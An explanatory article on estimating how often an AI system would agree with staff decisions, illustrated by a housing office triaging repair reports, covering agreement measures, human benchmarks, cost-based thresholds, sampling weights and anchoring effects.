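# Predicting how often an AI system will agree with human decisions, and using the prediction to decide when to automate

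## The problem: when past agreement justifies handing decisions to an AI

Many organisations pay people to make the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as which label fits a photograph or how soon someone must visit a leaking pipe. An AI system can often propose these decisions much more cheaply. If it would nearly always agree with the staff, they could leave the decisions to it. But the organisation can't check for agreement on future cases, because no person has decided them yet. It can only predict how often the AI would agree from past cases that both a person and the AI have decided.

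The comparison sample is the set of cases that both the human and the AI have decided. The agreement rate is the share of these cases in which the AI's decision matches the human's, and the disagreement rate is the share in which it doesn't. The handover is the point at which the AI starts deciding some or all cases without a human checking each one.

Suppose a housing office receives 20,000 repair reports a month from tenants. Staff read each report and mark it urgent or routine. About 5%, or 1,000 a month, are urgent. The office has tried an AI system on 400 reports that staff also marked, and the AI agreed with staff on 380 of them, an agreement rate of 95%. The manager wants to know whether the AI can take over the marking.

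The office is fictional, but social landlords in England do this kind of sorting every day, and since October 2025 they have done it under legal deadlines. Awaab's Law, named after a two-year-old who died in 2020 after prolonged exposure to mould at home, gives landlords 24 hours to investigate an emergency hazard and make it safe, and ten working days to investigate a significant one, according to the government's page *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector*. Telling the two apart takes judgement. The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Awaab's Law* (2026), a guide to sorting reports, deliberately sets no thresholds for temperature or the amount of mould. Landlords have to ask what a "reasonable landlord" would do for these particular tenants. In the guide's examples, widespread mould is an emergency in the home of a pregnant tenant with breathing trouble, but a significant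 hazard in the home of two adults who report no special vulnerability. Nobody could write that judgement down as a rule and mark the AI against it. The decisions of experienced staff are the closest thing to correct answers, so the AI should be measured by how often it agrees with them.

### From 400 reports to the next 20,000

The 400 reports are a sample, and the population is every report the office would hand over, at 20,000 a month, until someone revisits the arrangement. The person and the AI agreed on 380 of the 400 reports, or 95%, but this is only an estimate of the population rate, which is what the manager needs. A population rate of 94% or 96% could easily have produced the same result. Over 20,000 reports a month, a 94% rate would mean 1,200 disagreements and a 96% rate would mean 800.

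People who test AI systems often confuse these two figures. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on similar questions in general. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test's makers could have picked other questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on such questions in general. Likewise, the AI's performance on these 400 reports matters to the housing manager only as a guide to its performance on the others.

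In some jobs, all the items already exist. Someone with 50,000 unlabelled photographs can draw a random sample from the full set. AWS's *Automate data labeling*, the documentation for Amazon's Ground Truth labelling service, describes a job of this sort, in which the service first sends a random sample of the items to human workers. Ground Truth does not offer automatic labelling for streaming jobs, in which new items keep arriving. The housing office also keeps receiving new reports. It cannot sample reports that its tenants have not yet sent, so it has to assume that next month's reports will be like the ones it has.

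The 95% would also be misleading if the AI had learned its job from the same 400 reports on which the office measured it. A system that merely stored the staff's answers would agree with them on all 400 but have no basis for answering the 401st. Real models do more than store answers, but training adjusts a model until its outputs match the examples, so a high score on those examples partly reflects the adjustment. The remedy is to measure agreement on held-out cases, which played no part in building the AI. Ground Truth splits the human labels for this purpose into a training set and a validation set. The validation set is 20% of the whole dataset when there are fewer than 5,000 items to label, and 10% when there are more.

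The same problem arises with an off-the-shelf language model that nobody has trained on the office's reports. Suppose the AI agrees with the human decisions on 360 of the 400 reports, and the office reads the 40 mismatches, rewrites the AI's instructions to deal with them, and runs the same reports again. If the AI now agrees on 380, some of the gain may hold on new reports and some may come from instructions that fit the quirks of those 400. The office can only tell by testing the new instructions on reports that nobody looked at during the rewrite.

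### Three possible handovers

Once the office has a held-out figure, it can hand over every decision to the AI. The AI then marks all 20,000 reports a month, and if the population rate is 95%, it will mark about 1,000 of them differently than staff would have. No one will see which 1,000, because no one else marks the reports.

The office can instead hand over only the reports on which the AI is confident. This requires a confidence score, a number the AI attaches to each decision to indicate how likely it is to be right or to match the human decision. The office picks a confidence threshold, lets the AI decide the reports that score at or above it, and sends the rest to staff. The automation rate is the share of all reports that the AI then decides alone. This approach is attractive if most of the 20 disagreements fell among reports with low scores, because staff would keep the reports on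 which the AI tends to differ from them. If the disagreements were spread evenly across high and low scores, using a threshold would save staff less work than handing over every report, without making the automated decisions any safer.

The remaining choice is to hand over nothing yet. It belongs with the other two because a procedure that always ends in some automation is not a real test. Cho and Sun (2026) include this choice in the method they describe in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*. In the systems they study, one AI component writes an answer and another scores it, sometimes over several rounds of revision. Human experts judge a set of pilot answers, and the organisation uses their verdicts to test candidate rules for releasing answers without review. Each rule combines a score threshold with a limit on the number of attempts. If the evidence supports none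 of the candidates, the organisation uses an "escalation-only" rule, which sends every task to a person.

Cho and Sun also tried the method on questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5% errors among released answers. The approved rules automated 2.50% of tasks on average when there were few expert evaluations, rising to 24.17% as evaluations accumulated, while errors stayed around 1.20%. The method did not retrain or modify the AI. The organisation could justify automating more tasks because it had more evidence about the AI, though people still handled about three quarters of them. For the housing office, "none yet" may likewise mean only that 400 reports are too few, and staff who keep marking reports alongside the AI add to the comparison sample as they work.

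### What has to stay the same

Each of these choices depends on the past agreement rate still holding next month, which requires three things to stay the same. The cases must be similar to those in the comparison sample. For example, 400 reports from June are weak evidence about agreement in a January with many burst pipes. The AI must keep the same model, instructions and threshold, because a new version has no record of agreement. Staff must also keep applying the same standard, so that they would still mark a report urgent in autumn if they would have marked it urgent in spring.

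The three together are called distribution stability. This is an assumption, and collecting more reports from the same period does not make it more likely to hold. Cho and Sun explicitly state the second part, that the AI components and the rules for running them stay fixed between the pilot and actual use. The third part can fail for reasons outside the office. Derby Homes, a real landlord, changed its repair categories and timescales in 2026 to prepare for the second phase of Awaab's Law. That phase, which the government set for 30 November, extends the deadlines for significant hazards to excess cold, electrical hazards and several others. An agreement rate measured under a landlord's old categories shows how often the AI matched decisions that staff no longer make.

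### Where organisations have used the idea

Data labelling, which produces the examples that machine-learning models learn from, fits the problem almost exactly. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* as "repeated decision making", in which a person chooses one of several labels for each example.

IBM researchers' 2020 demonstration, *AI Assisted Data Labeling*, presented a labelling tool that could take over partway through the job. Users began by labelling by hand, then worked with suggestions from the AI, and moved to automatic labelling through a series of "readiness checkpoints". *Semi-Automated Data Labeling* (Desmond, Duesterwald and colleagues, 2021) described a system in which the model learned from the labeller's choices while the software tracked how often the two agreed. At each checkpoint the labeller could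 delegate the rest of the task, and so had to judge whether the agreement shown was high enough. In a follow-up, *AI Assisted Data Labeling with Interactive Auto Label* (Desmond, Brachman and colleagues, 2022), people could review predicted labels in groups before applying them. Amazon's Ground Truth works item by item instead. For images and text, it looks for a confidence threshold at which it expects at least 95% of the automatic labels to match those human labellers would have given, and customers cannot change that percentage. According to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*, Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

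The same question comes up when AI models grade the answers of other AI models, a job that people used to do and that often has no correct answer apart from human opinion. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the AI with each human annotator in turn and supports replacement if the AI does about as well as, or better than, at least half of them. This test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes several human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Across 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompting technique. Success depended mainly on the task, so a manager learns rather little about repair reports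 from hearing that an AI has replaced human judges somewhere else.

Government departments have had to decide whether to use AI to analyse public consultations, where someone otherwise has to read thousands of written responses and record the themes in each. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares an AI tool with human analysts using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partly matching sets of themes. The tool scored 0.75 against analysts who had worked independently, and 0.93 on live consultations, where researchers started from the tool's output and corrected what they disagreed with. The two scores come from different sets of questions, so seeing the AI's answer first may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it. The department concluded that a formal check of the tool's theme assignments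 could be optional.

A closer parallel to the housing office is a consultation on disability benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department wanted to use a sample to judge whether a tool called Consult could analyse the full set of responses. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of 70,738 responses. Two people who reviewed the same responses gave identical themes for only 65% of them, so 73% is better than it sounds. But the reviewers saw the AI's answer first, which makes agreement easier than if they had chosen themes unprompted. The consultation was also still open when this work began, and later responses might have been different. After it closed, the team therefore sampled 200 more responses to each of the 17 questions and had one reviewer check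 each response. The result was again 73%, which the team took as support for using Consult on the full consultation.

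## Defining agreement and setting the level required

The housing office's AI agreed with staff on 380 of 400 reports, or 95%. If those reports were typical, staff marked 20 of them urgent and 380 routine, so an AI that ignored the text and always answered "routine" would also have agreed with staff 95% of the time. The manager can't tell from this figure whether the office's AI is doing that, and needs a measure of agreement that would show it.

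### Raw agreement, agreement by type and kappa

The agreement rate, also called raw agreement, gives equal weight to matches on routine and urgent reports. Since there are 19 routine reports for every urgent one, the rate mostly reflects how the AI handles routine reports.

Agreement by type measures agreement separately for each type of human decision. The office takes the 20 reports that staff marked urgent and counts how many the AI also marked urgent, then does the same for the 380 routine ones. The always-routine AI scores 0% on the urgent reports and 100% on the routine ones.

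Cohen's kappa (κ) is a single number that allows for the agreement two deciders would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the person and the AI each kept their own overall proportions of "urgent" and "routine" but assigned them to reports at random. It equals the share of reports the person marks urgent times the share the AI marks urgent, plus the same product for routine. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

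For the always-routine AI, the person marks 95% of reports routine and the AI marks 100% routine, so Pₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Pₒ is also 0.95, so the top of the fraction is zero and kappa is zero.

Here are three possible AIs, each of which agrees with staff on exactly 380 of the 400 reports:

| AI | Urgent reports matched (of 20) | Routine reports matched (of 380) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
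|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always routine | 0 | 380 | 95% | 0 |
| Even-handed | 10 | 370 | 95% | 0.47 |
| Cautious | 18 | 362 | 95% | 0.62 |

The same effect appears in medical data. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, studied more than 1.1 million Chinese couples who had a free health check before trying to conceive. About 5% later had an abnormal birth outcome, so a rule that called every pregnancy low-risk would have been right nearly 95% of the time, but it would never have warned anyone. The doctors were right 73.63% of the time, because they flagged about a quarter of the couples as high-risk.

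When one label dominates, kappa can be low even if raw agreement is high. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators checked the output of an AI pipeline and judged the great majority of it correct. Their raw agreement was high, but kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one of them gave the same answer throughout. The paper attributes this to a known "prevalence paradox" and also reports Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three AI evaluators answered "false" to nearly everything in one category. That paper, by contrast, treats the low kappa as a sign that the evaluators disagreed about which few answers deserved a "true".

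Whether a low kappa is a real warning depends on how much the rare label matters. For the housing office, the rare label matters most, so a kappa near zero is a real warning. Gwet's AC1 would give the always-routine AI about 0.95, which brings back the problem that kappa was supposed to solve. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentages alongside the chance-corrected figures, since either can mislead alone. For repair reports, agreement by type is probably the most useful measure because it shows the manager which mistakes the AI makes, although 20 urgent reports are few to judge from.

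### Whose decision the AI has to match

So far "the human decision" has meant whatever staff recorded, but people differ in their decisions, sometimes greatly. Feng and colleagues found that, among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the share of normal pregnancies flagged as risky averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Some doctors flagged almost every couple and others hardly any, so no AI could agree with all of them.

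The office could ask the AI to match one person, the majority of a panel, or the same person deciding again on another day. A simplified example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose every report has a usual answer, and each member of staff gives it 90% of the time and slips the other 10%, independently of anyone else. Two members of staff then agree when both give the usual answer or both slip, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The same calculation applies to one person who marks a report twice, some weeks apart, and has forgotten the first marking.

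An AI that always gives the usual answer would agree with any one person on 90% of reports, which is more often than that person agrees with their own earlier marking. No AI could do better, because nobody can predict random slips. A majority of three people gives the usual answer about 97% of the time, because two of them rarely slip on the same report.

| Who is deciding | Agreement with one person | Agreement with a majority of three others |
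|---|---|---|
| Another member of staff | 82% | 88% |
| An AI that always gives the usual answer | 90% | 97% |

An AI that scores 88% could be exactly as good as the staff or slightly worse than perfect, depending on what the office compared it with.

Matching one person makes sense when that person, such as a senior surveyor, has the final say, and *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a variant for a single expert. If the AI will replace whoever is on duty, the office should compare it with a typical member of staff. A panel majority better reflects what the office as a whole would decide, but it requires several decisions per report. Having people decide some of their old reports again takes little work and shows how much of the disagreement comes from people being inconsistent with themselves.

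Using the majority label can also hide a minority view that has merit. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different standards. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed the paper's test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. Suppose two of three housing officers treat mould in a child's bedroom as routine, and the third, who once worked in public health, treats it as urgent. The majority label will always be "routine". The office might want to resolve this disagreement before it automates the decision.

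### Human disagreement as the benchmark

An AI's score means little without a human score on the same cases, because the attainable score depends on how much people disagree. In the disability-benefits consultation, the AI's score of 73% looked respectable only because two human reviewers had agreed with each other 65% of the time.

In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators and 54 AI models each scored 1,994 answers to questions by comparing each with a reference answer. A full answer earned 1, a partial one 0.5 and a failure 0. The average kappa between pairs of human annotators was 0.801.

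The researchers first dropped models whose scores did not correlate strongly with the human average, which left 36. Correlation alone wasn't enough, because a model that marks every answer a little too harshly can correlate almost perfectly with people while rarely giving the same score. The researchers then grouped each model with the three humans and measured how far its average kappa was from the human average, in standard deviations of the human pairs. They called the 23 models within one standard deviation "human-like" and the four that were more than one above, with kappas from 0.804 to 0.813, "super-consistent".

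Han and colleagues offer two explanations for those four. The models may find the right score more reliably than any one person does, or they may follow the majority view and miss subtleties over which people reasonably differ. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. The first is at least possible because, as in the simplified example above, an AI without random slips agrees with people more than they agree with each other. The "super-consistent" label is also rather unreliable. The human standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and because the calculation is done separately for each group, one model with a kappa of 0.806 counted as human-like while another with 0.804 counted as super-consistent.

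The housing office should not adopt 0.801 as its target either, because those annotators had a reference answer in front of them and had passed a pilot that required 80% accuracy. People agree much less on harder judgements. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners graded 15 Thai bar-exam essays with an average kappa of 0.47 (in a version that gives credit for near misses), compared with 0.71 among three AI models. Nearly all of the gap came from three essays on a point the regulations did not cover. On the other twelve, the humans were almost as consistent as the models.

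Researchers often measure an AI against a pooled label, such as the median of several people's ratings, and then compare the result with how well individual people agree with each other. This favors the AI, because only the AI is measured against the pooled label, which has fewer random slips than one person's ratings. In the simplified example, an AI no better than the staff would agree with the majority 88% of the time, while the staff agreed with one another 82% of the time, so the AI would appear six points better.

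*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in three published sets of ratings from software engineering. The first had 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three human ratings. The second had 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes explaining a change, with six ratings each. The third had nine students' readability ratings of 124 code snippets. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle several raters and ordered scales.

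To give the human the same advantage, they hold out one rater, score that person against the median of the others, and repeat this for every rater. On readability, Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the pooled label, while the students scored 0.23 with one another, so the model seemed better than a student. But a held-out student scored 0.40 against the median of the other eight, so the model was behind on this comparison, although with 124 snippets the difference could still be due to chance.

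The researchers also separately analyzed the half of the commit messages on which the six raters disagreed most, differing by at least two points on how well the message explained the reason for the change. GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the pooled label, compared with 0.40 among the raters. A held-out rater scored 0.57, which was not statistically significantly different from GPT-4's score. GPT-4 still had a small but significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with each rater individually.

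The matched comparison wasn't enough for the most disputed code summaries. GPT-4-turbo still beat the held-out human by 0.43 at judging whether a summary covered the code's content. But the researchers had picked those summaries because the human raters disagreed, which guarantees a poor human score. Any rater whose ratings weren't used in the selection, as the AI's weren't, will look good on such items. To check this, the researchers put a human in the AI's place. They set one rater aside, picked the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and scored the set-aside rater against those two. That rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

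Over all items, the best AI from each original study scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons, though by only 0.03 in one. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all since superseded, brought no consistent improvement. Results varied by task. CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52 on readability, against 0.40 for the human. He and colleagues recommend limiting any claim that an AI can replace people to the kinds of case where the evidence supports it, and keeping people on the contested ones. The housing office would therefore have at least two people mark some of the same reports, then check how the AI does where they agree. If the AI departs from staff on reports they all find obvious, their disagreement on other reports does not justify its answers.

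### Setting the required level from costs

A human benchmark shows whether the AI is about as good as another colleague, but not whether that is good enough to stop checking. Published tests usually settle this with a fixed allowance for how much worse the AI may do. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* compares how often the AI fits the rest of the group at least as well as a held-out person does with how often that person fits at least as well as the AI. The AI's rate may be lower by 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd-workers, to reflect the cost and effort of human work. Omar and colleagues instead let the AI raise the disagreement within a group of three by up to a tenth of its existing level. They advise against using their test when people barely agree, because in simulations an AI that answered at random began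 to pass once chance-corrected human agreement fell below 0.1.

An organisation that knows its costs can work out its own level. Let R be the cost of having a person review a case, C the average cost of a disagreement, and d the disagreement rate. Handing over a case saves R and brings an expected cost of d × C. Automation pays when

d × C < R, or equally d < R / C.

Suppose a review costs $4 and a disagreement costs $60, counting wasted visits, complaints and damage that got worse in the meantime. Automation breaks even at a disagreement rate of 4/60, or 6.7%, so the AI must agree with staff on more than 93.3% of reports to save money. At 95% agreement, disagreements cost an average of $3 per report, so the office saves $1 per report, or $20,000 a month on 20,000 reports. At 92%, they cost $4.80 per report, and the office loses $16,000 a month.

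The cost of running the AI reduces the saving, so at 40 cents a report, the required agreement rises to 94%. It rises further when human work is cheap. If a review cost only $1, the AI would have to agree on more than 98.3% of reports. Mistakes therefore wipe out the saving most easily on quick and easy decisions, even though these seem the natural ones to automate.

The tolerance, α (unrelated to Krippendorff's α), is the highest disagreement rate the organisation accepts among automated cases. The break-even rate is its upper limit, but a sensible office would set the tolerance lower, because automating at break-even adds risk for no gain and the $60 figure is a guess.

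That $60 also averages over two very different mistakes. If the AI marks a routine report urgent, someone makes an unnecessary trip. If it marks an urgent report routine, a family may spend the weekend with water coming through the ceiling. Say the unnecessary trip costs $30 and the missed urgent report $500. The three AIs from the earlier table, all with 95% agreement, now look like this:

| AI | Urgent reports missed | Routine reports marked urgent | Cost of disagreements per report |
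|---|---|---|---|
| Always routine | 20 | 0 | $25.00 |
| Even-handed | 10 | 10 | $13.25 |
| Cautious | 2 | 18 | $3.85 |

Only the cautious AI costs less than the $4 review. The office must now check two error rates instead of a single agreement rate. It multiplies the share of all reports that are missed urgent ones by $500 and the share wrongly marked urgent by $30, and the two results must add up to less than $4. Even for an AI that never raised a false alarm, missed urgent reports would have to make up less than 0.8% of all reports. Since 5% of reports are urgent, the AI would have to catch more than 84% of them.

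Unequal costs can even make lower agreement preferable. Feng and colleagues give the standard rule for minimising expected cost: raise the alarm whenever the probability of trouble exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Here that is 30/530, so the AI should mark a report urgent if there is more than about a 5.7% chance that it is. (This cut-off is separate from the confidence threshold, which determines whether a person decides instead.) An AI that catches 19 of the 20 urgent reports and wrongly marks 30 routine ones urgent agrees with staff on only 92.25% of reports, so it fails the 93.3% test. Yet its disagreements cost $3.50 per report, less than those of the cautious AI. A manager who insisted on raw agreement would have rejected the cheapest of the four AIs.

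Some managers will not want to put a price on a missed emergency. They can set a separate maximum for missed urgent reports and apply the cost formula to the rest.

### Agreement and correctness

It can't be quite right to treat every disagreement as a $60 loss caused by the AI, as the formula does. If colleagues who cover for each other agree on only 82% of reports, they already disagree on 18%, and the office presumably doesn't lose $60 each time. In that example, even a perfect AI would agree with one person on only 90% of reports, so it would fall short of the required 93.3% because of that person's mistakes.

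If the outcome eventually becomes known, an organisation can score people and AI against it. Feng and colleagues did this with the couples' health checks, because the records contained both the doctor's risk assessment and the result of the pregnancy. They calculated two rates for each of the 584 doctors who had more than 300 patients. The true positive rate is the share of abnormal births the doctor had flagged as risky, and the false positive rate is the share of normal births the doctor had flagged as risky.

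They then trained an algorithm on the couples' records to predict the outcome. It gives each couple a risk score and flags those above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more abnormal births but also flags more healthy couples. Plotting the algorithm's two rates for every cut-off gives a curve, and each doctor is a single point on the same graph. If some point on the curve has both a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than the doctor, the algorithm does better at that cut-off however the two errors are weighted, at least if the doctor weighs them the same way for every patient.

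A few hundred patients give only a rough estimate of a doctor's rates, so the researchers calculated how probable different true values were, given that doctor's record. They replaced a doctor only if the algorithm, at a single cut-off, beat at least 95% of that distribution. This rule replaced 269 of the 584 doctors. On cases set aside for the final test, the algorithm and the remaining doctors together flagged 33.2% of abnormal births, up from 22.6% for the doctors alone, while false alarms fell from 20.7% to 18.6% of normal births. When the researchers reversed the burden of proof, making the algorithm the default and keeping only doctors who were clearly better, the number who stayed fell from 315 to six or seven, depending on the test.

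Agreement would have been a poor target here. The researchers also considered a model trained to predict the doctors' judgments, and on these data it did not appear to improve on the doctors' overall record. Their results have limits. Even with the algorithm's help, two thirds of abnormal births went unflagged. Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of the doctors' accuracy, because a warning that led a couple to take successful precautions would count as a false alarm.

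Disagreement with an AI sometimes reveals that the human answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts who supplied the answers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and computing tools, at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the corrections, the AI's answer was right in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. An organisation that relied on the first count would have underrated the AI and kept the errors.

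The housing office can do something similar on a small scale. Suppose a senior officer rereads the 20 disputed reports without knowing which decision came from the AI. She finds the AI wrong on 12 and the staff wrong on four, and thinks either decision is defensible on the other four. If a wrong decision costs $60 whoever makes it, the AI's 12 errors cost $720, but using the AI avoids $240 of staff errors. The net cost is $480, or $24 per disagreement. The break-even disagreement rate therefore rises from 6.7% to 16.7%, and the required agreement falls from 93.3% to 83.3%. The 380 reports on which both agreed may also contain errors. These don't affect the calculation, because the office would have made them anyway, but it won't find them by rereading only the disputed reports.

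The physicists could redo a calculation to see who was right, but the senior officer can only give another opinion, and many decisions have no better check. Omar and colleagues point out that in tasks such as judging the quality of a response, human judgement defines the correct label. The "reasonable landlord" standard for repair reports depends on human judgement in much the same way. Outcomes help a little, because a ceiling that collapses a week after someone marked the report routine is good evidence of a mistake. But if a plumber fixes a leak the same afternoon, nobody learns whether it could have waited, so the office will hear about some missed emergencies but almost no false alarms.

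Some evidence suggests that agreement is a fair substitute for accuracy when the people are competent. One of the image collections that Omar and colleagues used comes with known correct labels, which human annotators matched 94% of the time. Nine combinations of AI model and prompting technique were at least as accurate as the humans, and eight passed the agreement test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. However, the images were easy, and people seldom disagreed about them. Omar and colleagues also acknowledge that a bias shared by the humans and the AI limits every test of this kind. If staff tend to take damp less seriously when the tenant writes in broken English, an AI with the same bias will agree with them on those reports.

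## Gathering comparisons that represent the remaining cases

Every agreement rate and cost so far came from the same 400 reports. These figures help the manager only if those 400 resemble the 20,000 a month that the AI would take over, and that depends on how the office chose the 400.

### Random draws and convenient ones

The simplest way to get a representative sample is to choose it at random. The office's software gives each incoming report a 2% chance of entering the comparison sample, which yields about 400 reports a month. Damp walls, blocked drains and broken boilers then appear in roughly the proportions in which tenants report them, as do kinds of report that nobody thought to list. The agreement rate in this sample directly estimates the rate for the whole month. The first 400 reports on a Monday morning would be easier to collect but less representative, because many would be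 about things that broke over the weekend.

Software that trains a model often uses active learning, which asks people to label the examples where the model's predictions are least certain, because those labels usually improve it the most. The labelling assistant from IBM Research uses this method. Labels gathered this way usually make the AI's agreement with people look too low, because an AI tends to be wrong most often where its predictions are uncertain. Desmond and colleagues note that choosing uncertain examples may also make labelling harder for people.

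Using whichever reports staff happened to mark can mislead in either direction. Agreement will look too high if trainees do most of the marking and get the simple reports, and too low if the log comes from a senior surveyor who handles the difficult ones.

Suppose 10% of reports are hard for the AI, perhaps because the tenant describes several problems in one long message. The office wants to learn about these, so it randomly samples 300 of them and only 100 of the others.

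| Kind of report | Reports a month | In the sample | Agreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the AI | 2,000 | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Other | 18,000 | 100 | 98 | 98% |

The AI agrees with staff on 338 of the 400 reports, or 84.5%. But three quarters of the sample is hard, compared with a tenth of the real work. Weighting each rate by its true share gives

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 98% = 96.2%.

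The raw figure predicts 3,100 disagreements a month, and the weighted figure predicts 760. The AI has to agree on more than 93.3% of reports to save money, so a manager who trusted the raw figure would have turned down an AI that was good enough. A sample with no hard reports would have made the AI look better than it is, with 98% agreement and only 400 predicted disagreements a month. Collecting more reports in the same proportions wouldn't correct the raw figure, which would still be about 84.5% with 3,000 hard reports and 1,000 others.

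### Weighting by the chance of selection

The same correction works when there are many kinds of case, or when every case has its own chance of selection. Let N be the number of cases in the population and πᵢ the probability that case i had of entering the comparison sample. Let aᵢ be 1 if the person and the AI agreed on case i and 0 if they didn't. The estimated agreement rate is

Â = (1/N) × Σ aᵢ / πᵢ,

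where the sum runs over the cases in the sample. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. It works because a case enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds aᵢ/πᵢ, so on average it contributes exactly aᵢ. Over many possible samples, the sum therefore averages out to the number of agreements in the whole population. If the office doesn't know N, it can divide by the sum of the weights, Σ 1/πᵢ, instead.

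In the example, each hard report had a 300 in 2,000 chance of selection, so each one in the sample represents 6.67 hard reports. Each of the other reports had a 100 in 18,000 chance, so each one in the sample represents 180. The 240 agreements on hard reports therefore count as 1,600, and the 98 agreements on other reports count as 17,640. The total is 19,240 out of 20,000, or 96.2% again.

The office may sample as many hard reports as it likes, provided that every report has some chance of being selected and the office knows what that chance is. Doing so makes the estimate less precise. One more disagreement among the 100 ordinary reports would have lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, or 180 reports a month. The office must also define "hard" by something it knows before comparing the answers, such as the length of the message or the AI's confidence score. If it calls reports hard because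 the AI got them wrong, it can't know how many of the other 19,600 are hard.

The formula fails when some cases have no chance of selection. The simplest form of active learning selects only the 400 reports with the lowest confidence scores. The other 19,600 have a πᵢ of zero, so no weighting of the sample can represent them. The office could fix this by giving every report at least a small chance of selection.

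When the excluded group is small, the office can at least calculate how much it could change overall agreement. Suppose the estimate of 96.2% covers 95% of reports, and the remaining 5% come in by telephone and were never sampled. If the AI disagreed with staff on every telephone report, overall agreement would be 0.95 × 96.2% = 91.4%. If it agreed on all of them, overall agreement would be 96.4%. The break-even point of 93.3% lies between these two figures, so the manager can't decide without sampling some telephone reports or keeping them out of the handover.

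The formula is also unreliable when nobody knows the probabilities, as is usually the case with reports that staff happened to handle. The office can try to estimate them from what it recorded, such as the type of repair and the day of the week. This works only if, among reports with the same recorded details, the ones staff handled are like the ones they didn't. If an officer picks out reports from tenants she knows to be frail, and the log doesn't mention frailty, weighting will not remove the bias. A random draw avoids the problem because the office sets the probabilities itself.

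### Why the person must decide first

The manager wants to know how often the AI would give the answer that staff would have given on their own. If staff see the AI's answer before deciding, the comparison measures how often they accept it, which is usually higher because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much seeing a model's suggestions changes people's labels. They hired 410 online workers to attach themes to quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Workers who saw no suggestions chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested, while workers who saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the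 screen presented them. GPT-4's average F1 score against the workers' labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own answers were the same. Unassisted workers applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to four quotes, while workers who saw the suggestions as text applied it to 19.

Those workers were not experts, and the themes left much room for interpretation, so this effect is probably near the largest that anchoring can produce. Still, the result makes it more likely that anchoring contributed to the Department for Transport's tool scoring higher on live consultations.

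The effect was much smaller in a courtroom. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A scoring system uses the person's age and criminal history to assess risk, and a fixed formula turns its scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases (75.5%) when the judge saw it, and in 659 of 943 (69.9%) when the judge did not. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For the housing office, even an increase of that size could raise an AI's agreement from 90%, which loses money, to over 95%, which seems to save money.

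How the AI's answer is presented to people also matters. Desmond and colleagues tested an assistant that predicted the most probable labels for each example. Of the 54 participants, 19 worked unassisted, 18 had a weak form of assistance and 17 had a strong form.

| Group | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI's top label | Agreement when that label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 72% | not reported | not reported |
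| Weak assistance | 79% | 45% | 11% |
| Strong assistance | 78% | 64% | 26% |

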